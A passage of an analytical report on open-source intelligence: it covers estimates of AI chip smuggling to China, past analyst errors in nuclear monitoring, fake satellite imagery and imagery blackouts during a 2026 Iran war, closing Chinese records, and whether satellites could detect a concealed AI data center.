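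Trade statistics avoid this problem. In a later Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to deceive China's. At Super Micro's prices, the gap would equal about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

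The gap could also have an innocent cause. China generally records imports by the country that made them, so a server that went from Malaysia through Hong Kong could appear as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The product code also covers servers without restricted chips. Even so, comparing the trade figures is probably the most useful new check, because it doesn't depend on guesses about sellers or detection.

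The newest figure is also one of the highest. On December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that data held by their firm, SemiAnalysis, show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Based on the power figures for xAI's two Memphis sites, that would be roughly 1.1 to 1.7 million H100e if the 1.5 gigawatts is all IT power, and less if it includes cooling. This is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range or slightly above it, but the SemiAnalysis figure may include another year of smuggling.

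### What would narrow the range

Court findings would help with the cases already on the list. A Super Micro trial might establish the actual number of smuggled chips, between about 29,000 H100e (for the $510 million of servers that the indictment specifies) and the full 141,000, but it would reveal little about smugglers who haven't been caught.

Random inspections could reveal more about the smuggled chips that go unseen. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed because it was already under suspicion, so the result can't be applied to other customers. If inspectors instead chose 400 servers at random from all those sold in Southeast Asia and could not find 5 percent of them, the true share missing would probably be between 3 and 7 percent. Analysts could multiply that share by total sales without having to guess a detection rate. Some missing servers would be in storage or lawfully resold, so inspectors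 would have to follow up on the ones they could not find.

Only Nvidia, its distributors or a government could draw such a sample, because outsiders don't have the sales lists. Grunewald and Fist propose two ways to collect similar data routinely. Owners would have to report serial numbers whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed location or owner within three months, and software on the chips would let owners prove that the chips were not in China.

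Inventories inside China would be the most direct evidence. If analysts had the serial numbers of 100 smuggled servers chosen at random in China, and could trace 30 of them to known cases, the detection rate would be about 30 percent. The B300 chips reported in China Telecom's network are a start, but a few chance finds are not a random sample. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes another clue, traces of Blackwell chips in the models themselves. These can suggest which chips a developer used, but not whether the chips were smuggled, since the developer might have rented them in Malaysia.

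A proper inventory of smuggled chips is unlikely soon. Ukrainian soldiers collected the Russian weapons whose parts RUSI traced, and Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over evidence. China's security services might also punish citizens who helped foreign researchers count servers.

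## How often are the analysts wrong, and what corrects them?

Nobody seems to have measured how often open-source analysts are wrong. Doing so would require a complete list of their claims and ground truth for each. The evidence consists mostly of examples that the analysts chose themselves. Albright and colleagues, for instance, base their review of the field on a few cases in which satellite images informed policymakers. Such examples are a biased sample because a group has much more reason to write about a missile base it found than about a suspicious building that turned out to be unimportant. Epoch AI's margin of error for data center power comes closest to an error rate, but it covers only one kind of estimate, at sites the group has already found.

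### Counting American warheads

The field's favorite success is Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris's 2010 estimate of 5,100 American warheads. The U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) gave the number as 5,113 on September 30, 2009. According to Korda, the two men had settled on their figure but not yet published it when the government released its own. Kristensen's response to the release, *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, compared the official number with their February 2009 estimate and reported a difference of 87 warheads. This second comparison is the fairer test because the February estimate was already public, and the error is still under 2 percent.

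But Washington had already disclosed a lot. It announced in 2004 that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and in December 2007 that it had done so. Kristensen gives the 2001 stockpile as 10,526 warheads. Half of that is 5,263, so an analyst with a good figure for 2001 could have used the announcements to estimate the reduced stockpile to within 3 percent.

The number of missiles was also known. Norris and Kristensen (2010), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*, list 450 land-based missiles and 288 on submarines, and name the bases. They still had to estimate how many warheads each missile carried and how many were in reserve, though some errors in those estimates can cancel out in a total. They were much less sure about retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which they put at "probably 3,500-4,500".

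A few years later, their estimate was good enough for them to notice an official's mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* describes how the official said in a talk that the stockpile had fallen 87 percent from its peak, which would have left 4,063 warheads. The federation's estimate was 4,650, so Kristensen asked him about the difference, and the official said he had made a mistake.

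This is a strong record for counting a well-documented arsenal. It is weak evidence of how well analysts find hidden sites, because Kristensen and Norris never had to find an American missile base. An analyst who overlooks a secret site can leave everything there out of an estimate.

### The big box in Myanmar

On August 1, 2009, The Sydney Morning Herald reported defectors' claims that Myanmar's military government was secretly building a nuclear reactor near a place called Naung Laing. *Big Odd Myanmar Box* (Lewis, 2009) recounts how, within days, several analysts and groups picked out the same huge building in the hills near Pyin Oo Lwin. They had worked from the same newspaper story and an older one from an opposition group, then looked for something strange nearby, so their agreement was not independent confirmation and showed only that the building was strange.

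Lewis writes that nobody had wanted to call the building suspicious in public. He posted about it after the Institute for Science and International Security had published its own analysis, since he saw no more harm in asking readers for ideas. The institute's *Imagery Brief of Tunnel Complexes and Unidentified Building in Myanmar* (2009) gives the building's coordinates and calls it "anomalous", but says that it has no obvious nuclear features. The institute also examined photographs of supposed secret tunnels and recognized one entrance as a penstock, a large pipe that carries water through a dam.

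The Federation of American Scientists' *A Sourcebook on Allegations of Cooperation between Myanmar (Burma) and North Korea* (2014) preserves the replies from Lewis's readers. One suggested the building was a missile silo and another a luxury resort. Some saw a stepped pyramid rising from a plain, until a reader who had made the same mistake posted cross-sections showing that the building sat in a cut in a hillside. The most useful comments came from someone who evidently knew power stations. This reader noticed there were no pipes, pumps or cooling towers, so the building was probably not a reactor.

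Sean O'Connor, who ran an imagery blog, reached the same conclusion in Arms Control Wonk's *O'Connor on the BOB* (2009). He found no water supply and no sign of the tunneling that defectors had described. He also gave the building's dimensions as 82 by 84 feet, while one of Lewis's readers had measured 82 meters on each side. O'Connor apparently wrote feet instead of meters, which made the floor area look about a tenth of its real size. The error didn't affect his argument about water.

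After disproving that location, O'Connor suggested, less convincingly, that the real nuclear site, if there was one, was farther east beside a river, partly because defectors had said the builders wanted mist to hide it. Satellite images can never disprove a story if people propose a new location whenever somebody checks the old one.

Direct evidence came in 2010 from Sai Thein Win, a former army major who brought out photographs from inside. The Ploughshares Fund's *Burma and Nuclear Weapons* quotes Geoffrey Forden, one of the experts who reviewed the smuggled files in Oslo that January. According to the files, the building and a near-identical one elsewhere were machine shops full of precision milling equipment. In *Understanding the military programmes of Burma*, Sai Thein Win explains that the builders had set both in enormous pits, so some people thought they were underground.

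There was no reactor in the box, but the analysts still disagreed about what the machine shops were for. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA director working with the exile broadcaster Democratic Voice of Burma, concluded that Myanmar's government was trying to develop a bomb. In *Expert says Burma 'planning nuclear bomb'*, he relies heavily on photographs of steel vessels known as "bomb reactors", which can turn uranium compounds into metal. For *Revisiting Bomb Reactors in Burma and an Alleged Burmese Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright and Walrond (2011) showed the pictures to a specialist in metal production. He said such vessels are also used to make rare earth metals, which Myanmar has deposits of, and that nobody could tell from the pictures which metal these were for.

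Lewis examined more of the equipment in Arms Control Wonk's *Myanmar Rare Earths Stuff* (2012) and found a possible rare earth use for much of it. He thought "I don't know" was a responsible answer, and it seems the right one here. Sai Thein Win still says that the generals wanted nuclear weapons and that one workshop made parts for the effort. He may be right about what they wanted, but Kelley himself thought the workmanship far too poor for a bomb. Kelley's case therefore depended on the generals' intent, and a photograph of a steel vessel is weak evidence of that.

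### A reversed photograph and a missing hole

The arms factory that villagers reported in 2014 was a different site, near Pauk in central Myanmar. The newsweekly *Unity* had alleged that it made chemical weapons. Dill and Lewis (2014), in *Suspect Defense Facility in Myanmar*, matched all three of the magazine's photographs to the site and found that *Unity* had printed its cover photograph as a mirror image. An analyst who missed the reversal could have compared the photograph with the correct site and concluded that they didn't match.

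Dill and Lewis compared the Pauk site with a suspected missile factory near Minbu and found a similar security gate, helipad and barracks. They could not determine what the Pauk factory made, but they wrote that its size and layout were "not consistent" with an ordinary arms factory. Lewis later said the factory looked exactly like the military's other plants. The two statements may be compatible, but the later one is much less alarming, and his later account omits the chemical weapons allegation. An analyst who has seen only one or two examples of a building type can't tell which features are unusual.

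The way a site was built can be a better test of a claim than its appearance. Lewis and his colleagues used this test on an alleged underground centrifuge plant at Matiran, in Iran. On flat ground, builders normally dig a huge hole, put up the building inside and cover it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz. Satellites photographed Matiran many times between 2004 and 2008, when the work supposedly took place, and none of the pictures shows a hole. The allegation came with a photograph of a heavy door, which the team traced to the warehouse of a company that makes safes. Lewis says the images alone did not conclusively disprove the claim, but together with the door they leave little support for it.

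### Three thousand Chinese warheads

In 2011 a Georgetown University study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. Phillip Karber, a former senior Pentagon official, had worked on it with his students for three years. According to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, they translated hundreds of documents, searched satellite images and obtained restricted Chinese military papers. Most of this material was about the tunnels where China hides its missiles. Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, points out that the warhead number was a small part of Karber's presentations. The number drew the attention because it was 10 to 15 times most other estimates.

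Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Lewis traced the number's origins, which Lewis describes in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). Karber had cited Chinese blog posts and written in an email that one figure, 2,350 warheads, originally came from a leaked Chinese military document. The blogs discussed an essay that circulated under a Singapore student's name. Most of the essay came from an anonymous 1995 post on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. Whoever wrote the post had not read the original report either, only a mathematics professor's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine.

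Kulacki went to Hong Kong and searched the back issues until he found the article. It did not cite a leaked document, so the professor had probably misremembered. Its figures closely resembled those in a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn. In both, for example, strategic missiles accounted for 34 percent of China's warheads. What had looked like several Chinese sources was probably one 25-year-old American estimate. One of the bloggers Karber cited had already noticed the resemblance.

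Lewis is not neutral, and he calls Karber's claims "utter nonsense". But Kulacki put the magazine article online, so readers could check the most important link themselves.

Another objection is that China appears to have produced too little plutonium for 3,000 warheads. Lewis assumes that a Chinese warhead contains 4 to 8 kilograms, so 3,000 would need at least 12 metric tons. Leaked US government estimates put China's entire production at 1.7 to 2.8 tons, enough for 700 warheads at most. Even the highest open-source estimate he cites, 5 tons, would be enough for only 1,250. The Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011) makes the same objection. The objection would fail if China had a large undiscovered production reactor, but reactors are among the harder things to hide.

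Karber asked why China would dig so many miles of tunnel for about 300 warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered that a country with a small force might well dig that much to protect it, for fear of losing it in a first strike. Zhang agrees in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*. Tunnel length is therefore poor evidence of the number of weapons, because a small arsenal needs hiding at least as much as a large one.

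SpaceWar's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* quotes a US defense official as saying there was "no change in our assessment". Lewis acknowledges that nongovernmental estimates of China's arsenal rely heavily on American government ones, so the official's statement is less independent of them than it sounds. Still, estimates of the arsenal were only around 350 warheads ten years later, so China's recent buildup doesn't show that the 2011 figure was right.

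### What corrects mistakes

In each of these cases, outsiders could correct the mistake because they could look at the same evidence. Anyone could examine the Myanmar building because the institute gave its coordinates. By contrast, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Exploring claims about secret nuclear sites in Myanmar* says that opposition groups and defectors gave too few specifics for anyone to check many of their sites. Analysts can easily publish the location and the image, and a group that withholds both is asking readers to trust it.

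Rival teams help most when they bring a different kind of knowledge. Albright and Walrond's metals specialist added more than another look at the satellite images would have. Better pictures wouldn't have corrected Epoch AI's mistake at Fairwater either. Rivalry can also make things worse, because an analyst who expects to be beaten to a story has less time to call a specialist.

Sources and funders may want a particular answer. The Democratic Voice of Burma opposed the government it was investigating, and Albright and Walrond warn that opposition groups often use unconfirmed nuclear claims to build international pressure. They add that independent experts rarely review such work before publication, although the broadcaster did show its files to Forden's group months before publishing. The skeptics have funders too, including the Ploughshares Fund, which supports efforts to reduce nuclear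 weapons and has given money to both Arms Control Wonk and the federation's warhead counts. None of this shows that money changed a conclusion, but readers should know who funded the work.

Stating a confidence level helps only if news reports include it. Coverage largely left out Albright's doubts about Kangson, and at Sakkanmol the single word "undeclared" was enough to start a diplomatic row. Coverage can leave out corrections too. The Washington Post ran a long article on Karber's study but, according to Lewis, would not print his letter or Kulacki's, so their rebuttals appeared mainly on specialist blogs. Karber did change his slides, but Lewis says he replaced the 2,350 figure with production numbers from the same bad source.

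Formal training is recent and small. Korda and his colleagues at the federation ran their first boot camp in June 2025 for just over two dozen people. Their second, in Montreal a year later, drew more than 250 applications. Participants learn to use mapping software, 3D models, flight tracking and freedom-of-information requests. At the first camp, staff from the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American nonprofit, taught ethical frameworks that participants applied to their investigations that week.

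Ethics matters partly because analysts' work can endanger other people. Myanmar detained the Unity reporters, and publishing a precise location or an unusual detail could help a government identify a source. A course can teach analysts to consider these risks before they publish. Nobody has yet shown that such training reduces errors, and people can publish satellite analysis without taking a course.

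### Fake satellite images

Until recently, analysts could usually assume that a satellite image was real and worry only about what it showed. In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted before-and-after pictures of what it said was a devastated US base in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported that the second picture was an AI-generated fake.

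AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* explains how fact-checkers showed that before-and-after pictures of an American base in Qatar were fake. The "before" picture was a Google Maps image of a different American base, in Bahrain. The "after" picture appeared to be a copy of that image with damage added, but it also contained buildings missing from the first. Google's detection tool then found an invisible watermark that the company's AI software leaves in pictures. Iranian missiles had reportedly hit the base in Qatar around that time, so a reader who checked only whether there had been an attack would have found support for the fake.

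Finding Google's AI watermark in an image shows that someone used Google's AI, but its absence doesn't show that the image is genuine, because other programs may not leave one. Comparing the image with another satellite image of the same place is a better check. After an attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, pictures online seemed to show the passenger terminal on fire. Vantor compared them with its own images, which helped confirm that the pictures were fake, according to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*.

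Newsrooms have been fooled too. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Der Spiegel and other German outlets published AI-generated images of the Iran war that had reached them through a network of agencies. Analysts who buy images directly from a satellite operator are much less exposed to fakes. Their risk is mostly at the start of an investigation, when a picture on social media prompts it. They can guard against this by getting a new image from the operator before publishing, but during the Iran war Planet withheld its images of the region for two weeks.

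## Who can cut off the data?

On April 4, 2026, Planet made its two-week delay indefinite, telling customers it would withhold new images of Iran and the surrounding region because the US government had asked every satellite company to do so. Analysts had used Planet's images to find China's silo fields at Yumen and Hami. In 2021 Good Authority, a political science site, wrote that commercial satellites let private organizations, rather than leaders in Beijing and Washington, decide when to reveal China's nuclear program. But those organizations still depend on companies to sell them images and on governments to keep records open.

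### The Iran war

The war began on February 28, 2026. In its first days, newsrooms used satellite images, many of them from Planet, to document damage to American bases. They also showed that the United States had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in a strike that killed about 175 people.

Planet tightened its restrictions in steps, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). On March 6 it put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. The indefinite hold in April covered everything collected since March 8, with case-by-case exceptions. Planet said it feared that Iran would use the images to target American and allied forces.

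Vantor also restricted its images. Its controls can limit who orders new images or buys old ones, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. The company said no government had required this. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet described a request to all providers in an email. This seems to contradict Vantor, though both accounts could be accurate if officials were vague enough. Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation, says intelligence officials acknowledged giving companies "guidance" on sensitive areas. It adds that some operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from American defense and intelligence agencies. Companies that depend so heavily on one customer would probably restrict images without being ordered to.

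The gaps extend well beyond Iran. Рудич lists Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) adds Gaza and southern Lebanon. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but in late November Militarnyi still described the restoration as partial.

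Protecting troops is a good reason to delay images briefly but a weaker reason to withhold them indefinitely. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center told CJR that two weeks is long enough to make a picture useless for targeting, and he guessed that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed. His argument works best for troops and vehicles, which move. An old picture of a fixed site such as a radar still helps an attacker, but Iran could already find fixed sites in images from before the war. The longer hold mainly hid damage. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran had its own sources, including a satellite that a Chinese company had built and launched.

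### Orders, requests and purchases

American satellite operators need a license from the Commerce Department. Under eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the department can order some of them to temporarily stop collecting or distributing certain images if the secretary of defense or state decides that national security or foreign policy requires it. This power is usually called shutter control. The difference between collecting and distributing matters a lot to analysts, because a withheld image may come out later, but nobody can recover what was never photographed.

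Since 2020 the power has not applied to a satellite whose images are much the same as those available from sources outside the American licensing system, such as foreign companies. This may be why the government made a voluntary request in 2026, though officials have not explained the choice. As of May 2026 the government had never formally used shutter control, according to CJR. No licensee, however, may distribute images of Israel sharper than those the department says are commercially available.

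The government can also buy the images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Doing this today would mean outbidding the customers of many companies in several countries.

In March 2025, just after President Trump paused intelligence and military aid to Ukraine, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukrainian accounts on its portal for commercial images that the government had bought. This was not a ban on sales, since companies were still free to photograph Ukraine, according to industry sources cited in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Users had their accounts back by March 12, a day after talks between the two countries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar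 satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). A think tank that bought its own images would have been unaffected. Anyone who gets images free through a government account could lose access as Ukraine did, for reasons unrelated to the images.

Other governments ask for restrictions too. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory because it feared Russia would use them. In autumn 2023, Planet and Vantor had limited or delayed images of Gaza.

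### How analysts worked around the blackout

Free data from European satellites remained available. The New York Times used it to show how widely Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used it to identify a suspected oil spill off Iran's Kharg Island. Bellingcat, an investigative group, mapped damage with a tool that uses radar data from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. Newsrooms turned to Airbus and to resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany for sharper images.

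The Washington Post went furthest, using satellite images Iran had published of what it said were more than a hundred successful strikes. The reporters had reason to distrust the images, so they compared them with the last sharp Planet images and with blurrier European ones. The Iranian images appeared genuine, and the Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Older Planet images also showed ten damaged structures that were missing from Iran's release. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt that the Iranian ones were real.

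The blackout was incomplete, at least for large, fixed targets that analysts already knew about. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. But ten-meter images can't replace sharper ones for every purpose. According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), the restrictions made it harder to identify what kind of building had been destroyed and with what weapon.

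Speed is also hard to replace. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, explained in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a delay mainly makes his team less certain while events are still developing. A two-week delay would hardly matter for monitoring a data center that takes two years to build. Losing the ability to discover new sites is worse. Discovery at Yumen depended on Planet photographing the desert before anybody had asked, whereas buying one image from Airbus requires knowing where to point the satellite.

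Free images are not guaranteed either. The Trump administration has defunded the next mission in NASA's Landsat series, another long-running source of free images, and told the agency to study handing the work to commercial providers. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers from a country outside American control, but it still needs to find a host country and funding.

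### China's closing records

China has restricted foreigners' access to its records since 2021, mostly without saying that investigators were the reason. In November of that year, as a new data protection law took effect, Chinese receiving stations stopped sharing ships' position signals with foreign companies. The number of signals available from Chinese waters fell by roughly 90 percent within weeks. Satellites can still pick up the signals, but they do so poorly in crowded ports, where thousands of signals overlap. This makes it harder for analysts to tell which ship was at which dock.

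In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, services that resell company register data, such as Qichacha and Tianyancha, began blocking users outside mainland China. Someone inside the country can still look up a firm, but a foreign group that asks a local contact to do so may endanger that person.

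Between 2021 and 2023, Hong Kong's company register replaced directors' home addresses and full identity numbers with correspondence addresses and partial numbers. The missing details are the best way to tell apart directors with the same name. C4ADS relied on that register for much of its study of Dandong Hongxiang. Analysts can still use older filings, but these don't help with a front company registered last year.

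China has not closed off all of its records. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia chips in procurement contracts dated as late as January 2026. But officials can learn from every published find which records to remove, and no other country holds a copy of a contract between a Chinese university and a Chinese dealer. Procurement notices are therefore probably the most fragile source on Chinese AI chips. The only real substitute is an archive saved before the records disappear.

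Customs data are easier to replace because both the exporting and importing countries record each shipment. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in April 2022, a few weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and analysts switched to figures from its trading partners. This works for national totals but less well for named companies, since few countries release records of single shipments. In 2022, India made it a crime to publish importers' and exporters' customs details without legal authority.

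The United States also withholds some trade data. It releases the cargo manifests of ships but not of aircraft, and in 2020 a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by the data vendor Panjiva to obtain the aircraft manifests. AI servers often travel by air because they are fairly light for their price. Importers can also ask customs to keep their names out of the ship manifests.

### Secrecy around American data centers

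American permits are public, but the name on them may not identify the company behind the project. Developers commonly buy land and apply for permits through newly created companies, and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy sought approval in 2024 for new gas plants to serve a customer called Laidley LLC. Laidley was a subsidiary of Meta, which confirmed its huge data center there that December.

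A shell company usually hides a site's owner for months rather than years. Once the building rises above ground, analysts may recognize the design, as Epoch AI did with Amazon's in Mississippi. A company that needs investors, workers and local approval for a gigawatt site also has reasons to announce it eventually.

The lack of figures on actual power and water use is a more lasting gap. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop The Oregonian newspaper from getting records of Google's water use, which the city treated as a trade secret. The city dropped the case the following year, and the records showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. Satellite images can't supply such a figure, and the newspaper got it only after a legal dispute of more than a year, even in a country with strong public records laws.

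### Money

The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At Vantor's minimum order, one new image a month at 30 cm resolution of each of the 96 sites on Epoch AI's hub would cost about $935,000 a year. Analysts can spend less by using older images or other suppliers, but they need money for images every year, and grants usually aren't renewed annually.

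The 2025 GovAI Fall Fellowship paid for the federation's own data center study. A fellowship can fund a good study of two sites, but not monitoring of them until 2030.

Losing a large funder can stop work that took years to set up. The MacArthur Foundation, long the biggest private funder of nuclear policy groups, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In early 2025 the US State Department ended its support for the Yale Humanitarian Research Lab's work tracking Ukrainian children taken to Russia, and the researchers temporarily lost access to the database they had built.

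The effect of a lapsed subscription depends on the satellite. Planet will normally have photographed a site during the gap, so a group that finds new money can buy the missing months. The highest-resolution satellites mostly photograph what customers order. If nobody ordered a picture during the few months when a data hall had no roof, analysts cannot recover its floor plan later.

Another problem with donated images is that the donor chooses them. Vantor's *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026), posted on March 7, says the company's News Bureau supplies thousands of journalists. It includes pictures of repairs at Natanz and argues that widely available images make facts harder to hide. CJR reported that most of the company's releases from the war showed damage to Iranian sites, and that its one-off releases from the Gulf stopped within days of the post. The pictures may all be accurate,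 but a newsroom that relied on them would have learned much more about Iran's losses than about America's.

### Would an AI dispute bring similar restrictions?

The Iran restrictions have already covered AI sites, though apparently by accident. The zone where Planet withheld images included the Gulf states, so it covered the data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An analyst could still have followed its construction with Sentinel-2 images or bought a picture from Airbus.

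In a dispute with China over AI that stopped short of fighting, Washington would probably not block images of China. American officials were pleased when outsiders found the silo fields, and they would have similar reasons to welcome pictures of an undeclared Chinese data center. They would be more tempted to restrict images of American sites, especially those that did military work. The gap in imagery over Edwards Air Force Base suggests that companies will accept limits inside the United States. The House Intelligence Committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts, which could give officials more leverage.

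Chinese companies could keep photographing the American sites. One of them, MizarVision, published images of US military activity during the Iran war. But the United States sanctioned it and two other Chinese firms in May 2026, so American groups generally can't buy from them, and many readers wouldn't trust their images. European satellites would be the best neutral source, as long as European governments stayed out of the dispute.

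China has no power over American or European satellites, so it would be more likely to close records than to block imagery, and it has already closed records in peacetime. Closing records would make it harder for analysts to trace chips but would have less effect on their ability to measure buildings, because they can photograph a large data center without China's permission but have no other public source for most of its purchasing contracts.

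If the dispute turned into a war, the first few months would probably resemble the Iran case. American companies would hold back images of any region with American forces in it, which could include much of China's coast and the western Pacific. Inland sites such as Huawei's campus at Horinger might stay visible longer, unless they became targets.

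## Could outsiders detect a concealed AI project?

Nearly all the AI sites that analysts have measured belong to companies that announced them. A government or company hiding an AI project would leave much less evidence. To expose the project, outsiders would have to establish that a large computing site exists, who uses it, and what software it trains or runs. The public evidence gets weaker at each step.

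Most research on hidden data centers comes from people who study how countries could check one another's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. They have made many calculations about power, heat and chips but have done very few real searches.

### How big a site could stay hidden?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI data centers had roughly the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s in mid-2024.

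Later estimates differ somewhat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) starts from 70 megawatts for the chips alone, gets about 150 after adding servers and networking, and allows up to 200 for newer chips. The last figure may be right for 100,000 newer chips, but each of those has the computing capacity of two or more H100s, so a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need less power. At the efficiency of the first computers installed at Colossus 2, it would need only about 86 megawatts of IT power.

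Even an 86-megawatt site is hard to hide, because it usually has rows of cooling units and either a large substation or its own power plant.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how AI computing sites become harder to identify from outside as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with several towers stands out. At 1,000 H100e, the chillers look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container and has ordinary air-conditioning units.

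Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with computing power equal to at least about 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is hiding them. This conclusion rests on a single test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software recognized every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

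False alarms are also a problem. If a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them, analysts would have 2,000 false leads to check while looking for one secret site. Buying sharper archive images of all 2,000, at the minimum order for each, would cost about $750,000.

Some of those false leads would be real data centers. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They think this is probably an undercount, because the study misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The study also predates most of the AI building boom. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use, so an unlisted 10-megawatt site could easily be doing other work, such as processing a bank's records.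 Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power around the clock, as data centers do. Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to mistake for AI data centers, because they are also buildings full of computers. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts.

All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the project. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They say concealment is the part of the problem they investigated least.

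### Could analysts count the chips instead?

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, because only a few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten try a rough version of this using Epoch AI's ownership data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips are linked to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are somewhere in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

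A million chips would make a very large cluster, but that number isn't a firm upper limit. A government could also take over chips that belong to a known company. Analysts' databases would still list the right owner, but the chips might have been moved or be doing different work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made another estimate for its July 2026 scenario, in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI computing. According to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The middle estimate was 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance of later detection. That is slightly more than Epoch AI forecast for all of Colossus 2, and it implies a world total of over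 100 million H100e, several times what companies had received by late 2025.

The group admits that its members disagreed about secret projects and that it is substantially uncertain. Its figures also assume much better information than outsiders have. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that investigators would trace chips through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. Without those records, analysts would presumably lose track of a larger share of the chips.

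### How the type of site changes the evidence

The table compares five kinds of site by the public signs that might remain. Field studies cover only the open campus. The other rows are judgments based partly on the research above.

| Type of site | Construction | Power and heat | Deliveries | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open campus | Visible from the first clearing | Substation, generators and fans outdoors | Often in company statements or trade records | Job advertisements, full parking lots |
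| Converted factory | Little new building | Power supply may already exist; new cooling may show | Resemble ordinary freight | Resemble factory workers |
| Underground | Visible while builders are digging | Heat still has to leave somewhere | Traffic at the entrances | Tunnelers, then technicians |
| Underwater | Shipyards and cable-laying ships | Power connection on shore; most heat disperses in the sea | Barges and cranes | Specialized marine crews |
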